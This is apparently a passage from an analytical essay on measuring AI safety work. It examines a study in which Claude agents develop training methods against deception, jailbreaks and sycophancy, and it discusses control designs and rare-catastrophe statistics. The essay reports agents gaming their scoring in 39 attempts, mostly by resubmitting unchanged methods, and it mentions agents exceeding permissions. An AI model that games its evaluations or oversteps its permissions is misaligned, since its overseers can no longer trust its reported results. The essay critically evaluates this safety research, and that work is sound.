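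Registering the first hypothesis made it harder to ignore its failure and report only the comparison that went well. According to The Decoder, the researchers fixed their estimates before they could see real usage data. The paper adds that the estimates used an update to the simulation made after GPT-5.4's release. The final estimates were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but they could not have informed the decision to release the model.

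Scoring the predictions also helped show where the errors came from. The researchers reran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removed any error from using conversations with the older model. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated environment was their main source. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Scoring predictions against a new release is similar to testing a projection on earlier years, except that the release provides data nobody could have used to design the method.

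### The claim for automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner claimed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could develop training methods that make other models safer. Another version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

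The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and seeing how it scored. Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark, or standard test, as

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

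A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. If the score is the share of safe replies, the fraction of the gap closed equals 1 minus the effect ratio, with the untrained model as the baseline. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so they could not succeed by improving one and neglecting the others. For example, closing 60, 60 and 1 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary mean of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of only 15 per cent.

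The untrained model is a reasonable baseline for testing whether the methods help, but it doesn't separate the effect of their safety content from the effect of any further training. One experiment on sycophancy partly addresses this. When the agents could use only plain training on public data, their best method closed 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 26 per cent without restrictions. The agents had chosen that data to reduce sycophancy, so neutral data would probably have done no better. Further training alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain on sycophancy, but the experiment covered only one failure, with one run under each condition.

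The researchers also picked models with plenty of room to improve, so regression to the mean could explain some of the gain. This bias should be small, because the benchmarks averaged around 200 examples and chance would usually move a score by only a few points.

The tests on unfamiliar material are the strongest part of the study. The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used those hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and kept a separate audit called Petri for the final test. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and then questions the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

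These precautions mattered because, in a side experiment, agents that optimised a single prompt injection benchmark closed 71 per cent of its gap, while the changes on two related benchmarks were −12 and 2 per cent. The audit showed that a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, the winning method had a harm rating of 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 of a mid-ranked method, though both were better than the untrained model's 7.5.

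The researchers checked the judges less closely. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model replies. That could reveal a bad benchmark, but not whether a judge makes different mistakes after training.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours to write down a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, which the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear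 about 8 points better than it was.

Anthropic's summary also compares the agents' 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for human researchers, but the 20 per cent is the average of six proposals. According to the text, the agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal between 62 and 71 per cent. A fairer test would give people as many attempts as the agents.

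The two accounts also make different claims about usefulness. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods improved safety "without degrading capabilities", whereas the paper claims only that its capability check "rules out a collapse". The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score for knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but the tests were so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would have counted as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If training had no effect on this skill, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because some share an untrained model, but chance is still a poor explanation.

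In a separate week-long experiment on a larger model, the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method that passed this check scored 21.6 on their combined safety measure. One that failed it scored 48.0, so without the check they could have reported more than twice the gain.

The researchers also looked for cheating by the agents and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

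In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The 65 per cent is probably an overestimate, because it was the highest of many scores on the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to do better on.

The study gives good evidence that the methods reduced these failures in small models, but much weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers than people. Chen and colleagues say that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in use and that they did not check whether the gains last after further training on other tasks. They have published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work.

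### Objections to the procedure

A control version needs to repeat only the stage of training under test, so it adds only as much computing as that stage used. If safety training takes 2 per cent of a model's computing budget, five control versions add 10 per cent. Developers can also save computing by running controls on small models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one neutral control for each of the ten failures would have taken about five hours on a single processor.

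This doesn't help when safety work spans all of training, such as removing dangerous material from all of the data. The only true control is then a second full-sized model trained without that work. Results from small models may not apply to a full-sized one, and Chen and colleagues checked their main methods only on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Randomly withholding a safeguard is harder to defend, because some people in the control group may suffer harm that the developer could have prevented. The best justification is a gradual release, which already makes some users wait, so the developer can randomise the order without making anyone wait longer. California's random workplace inspections were defended on similar grounds, since inspectors could not visit every firm at once. Developers can also test a safeguard on simulated conversations, in which no user sees a harmful reply.

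Releasing a safeguard to users in random order is still wrong if the developer already has good evidence that it prevents serious harm and could give it to everyone immediately. A user's consent is not enough to justify the delay when the victim would be someone else, such as the target of a scam. For the most serious risks, the developer may have to release the safeguard to everyone and accept a weaker comparison.

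Rare catastrophes provide too few events to count, whatever the study design. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million with no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million. Detecting a halving of the rate in real use would take roughly 470 million conversations in each group, and about 47 catastrophes in the group without the safeguard.

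Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then adjusting the result to correct for this. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1 per cent of conversations that concern laboratory work, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A simulation of 1 million such conversations should then contain about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the rate for all conversations. Testers can also count less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent exceeding its permissions.

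Both methods depend on choosing the right cases to examine. The estimate misses any failures outside the chosen 1 per cent, and a safeguard that prevents minor breaches may not prevent major ones. Old conversations are also of little use for assessing dangers that arise only from a new model's added capabilities.

Some safety research problems have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on such problems could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Outsiders who repeated the work with the same flawed measure would probably get the same wrong answer.
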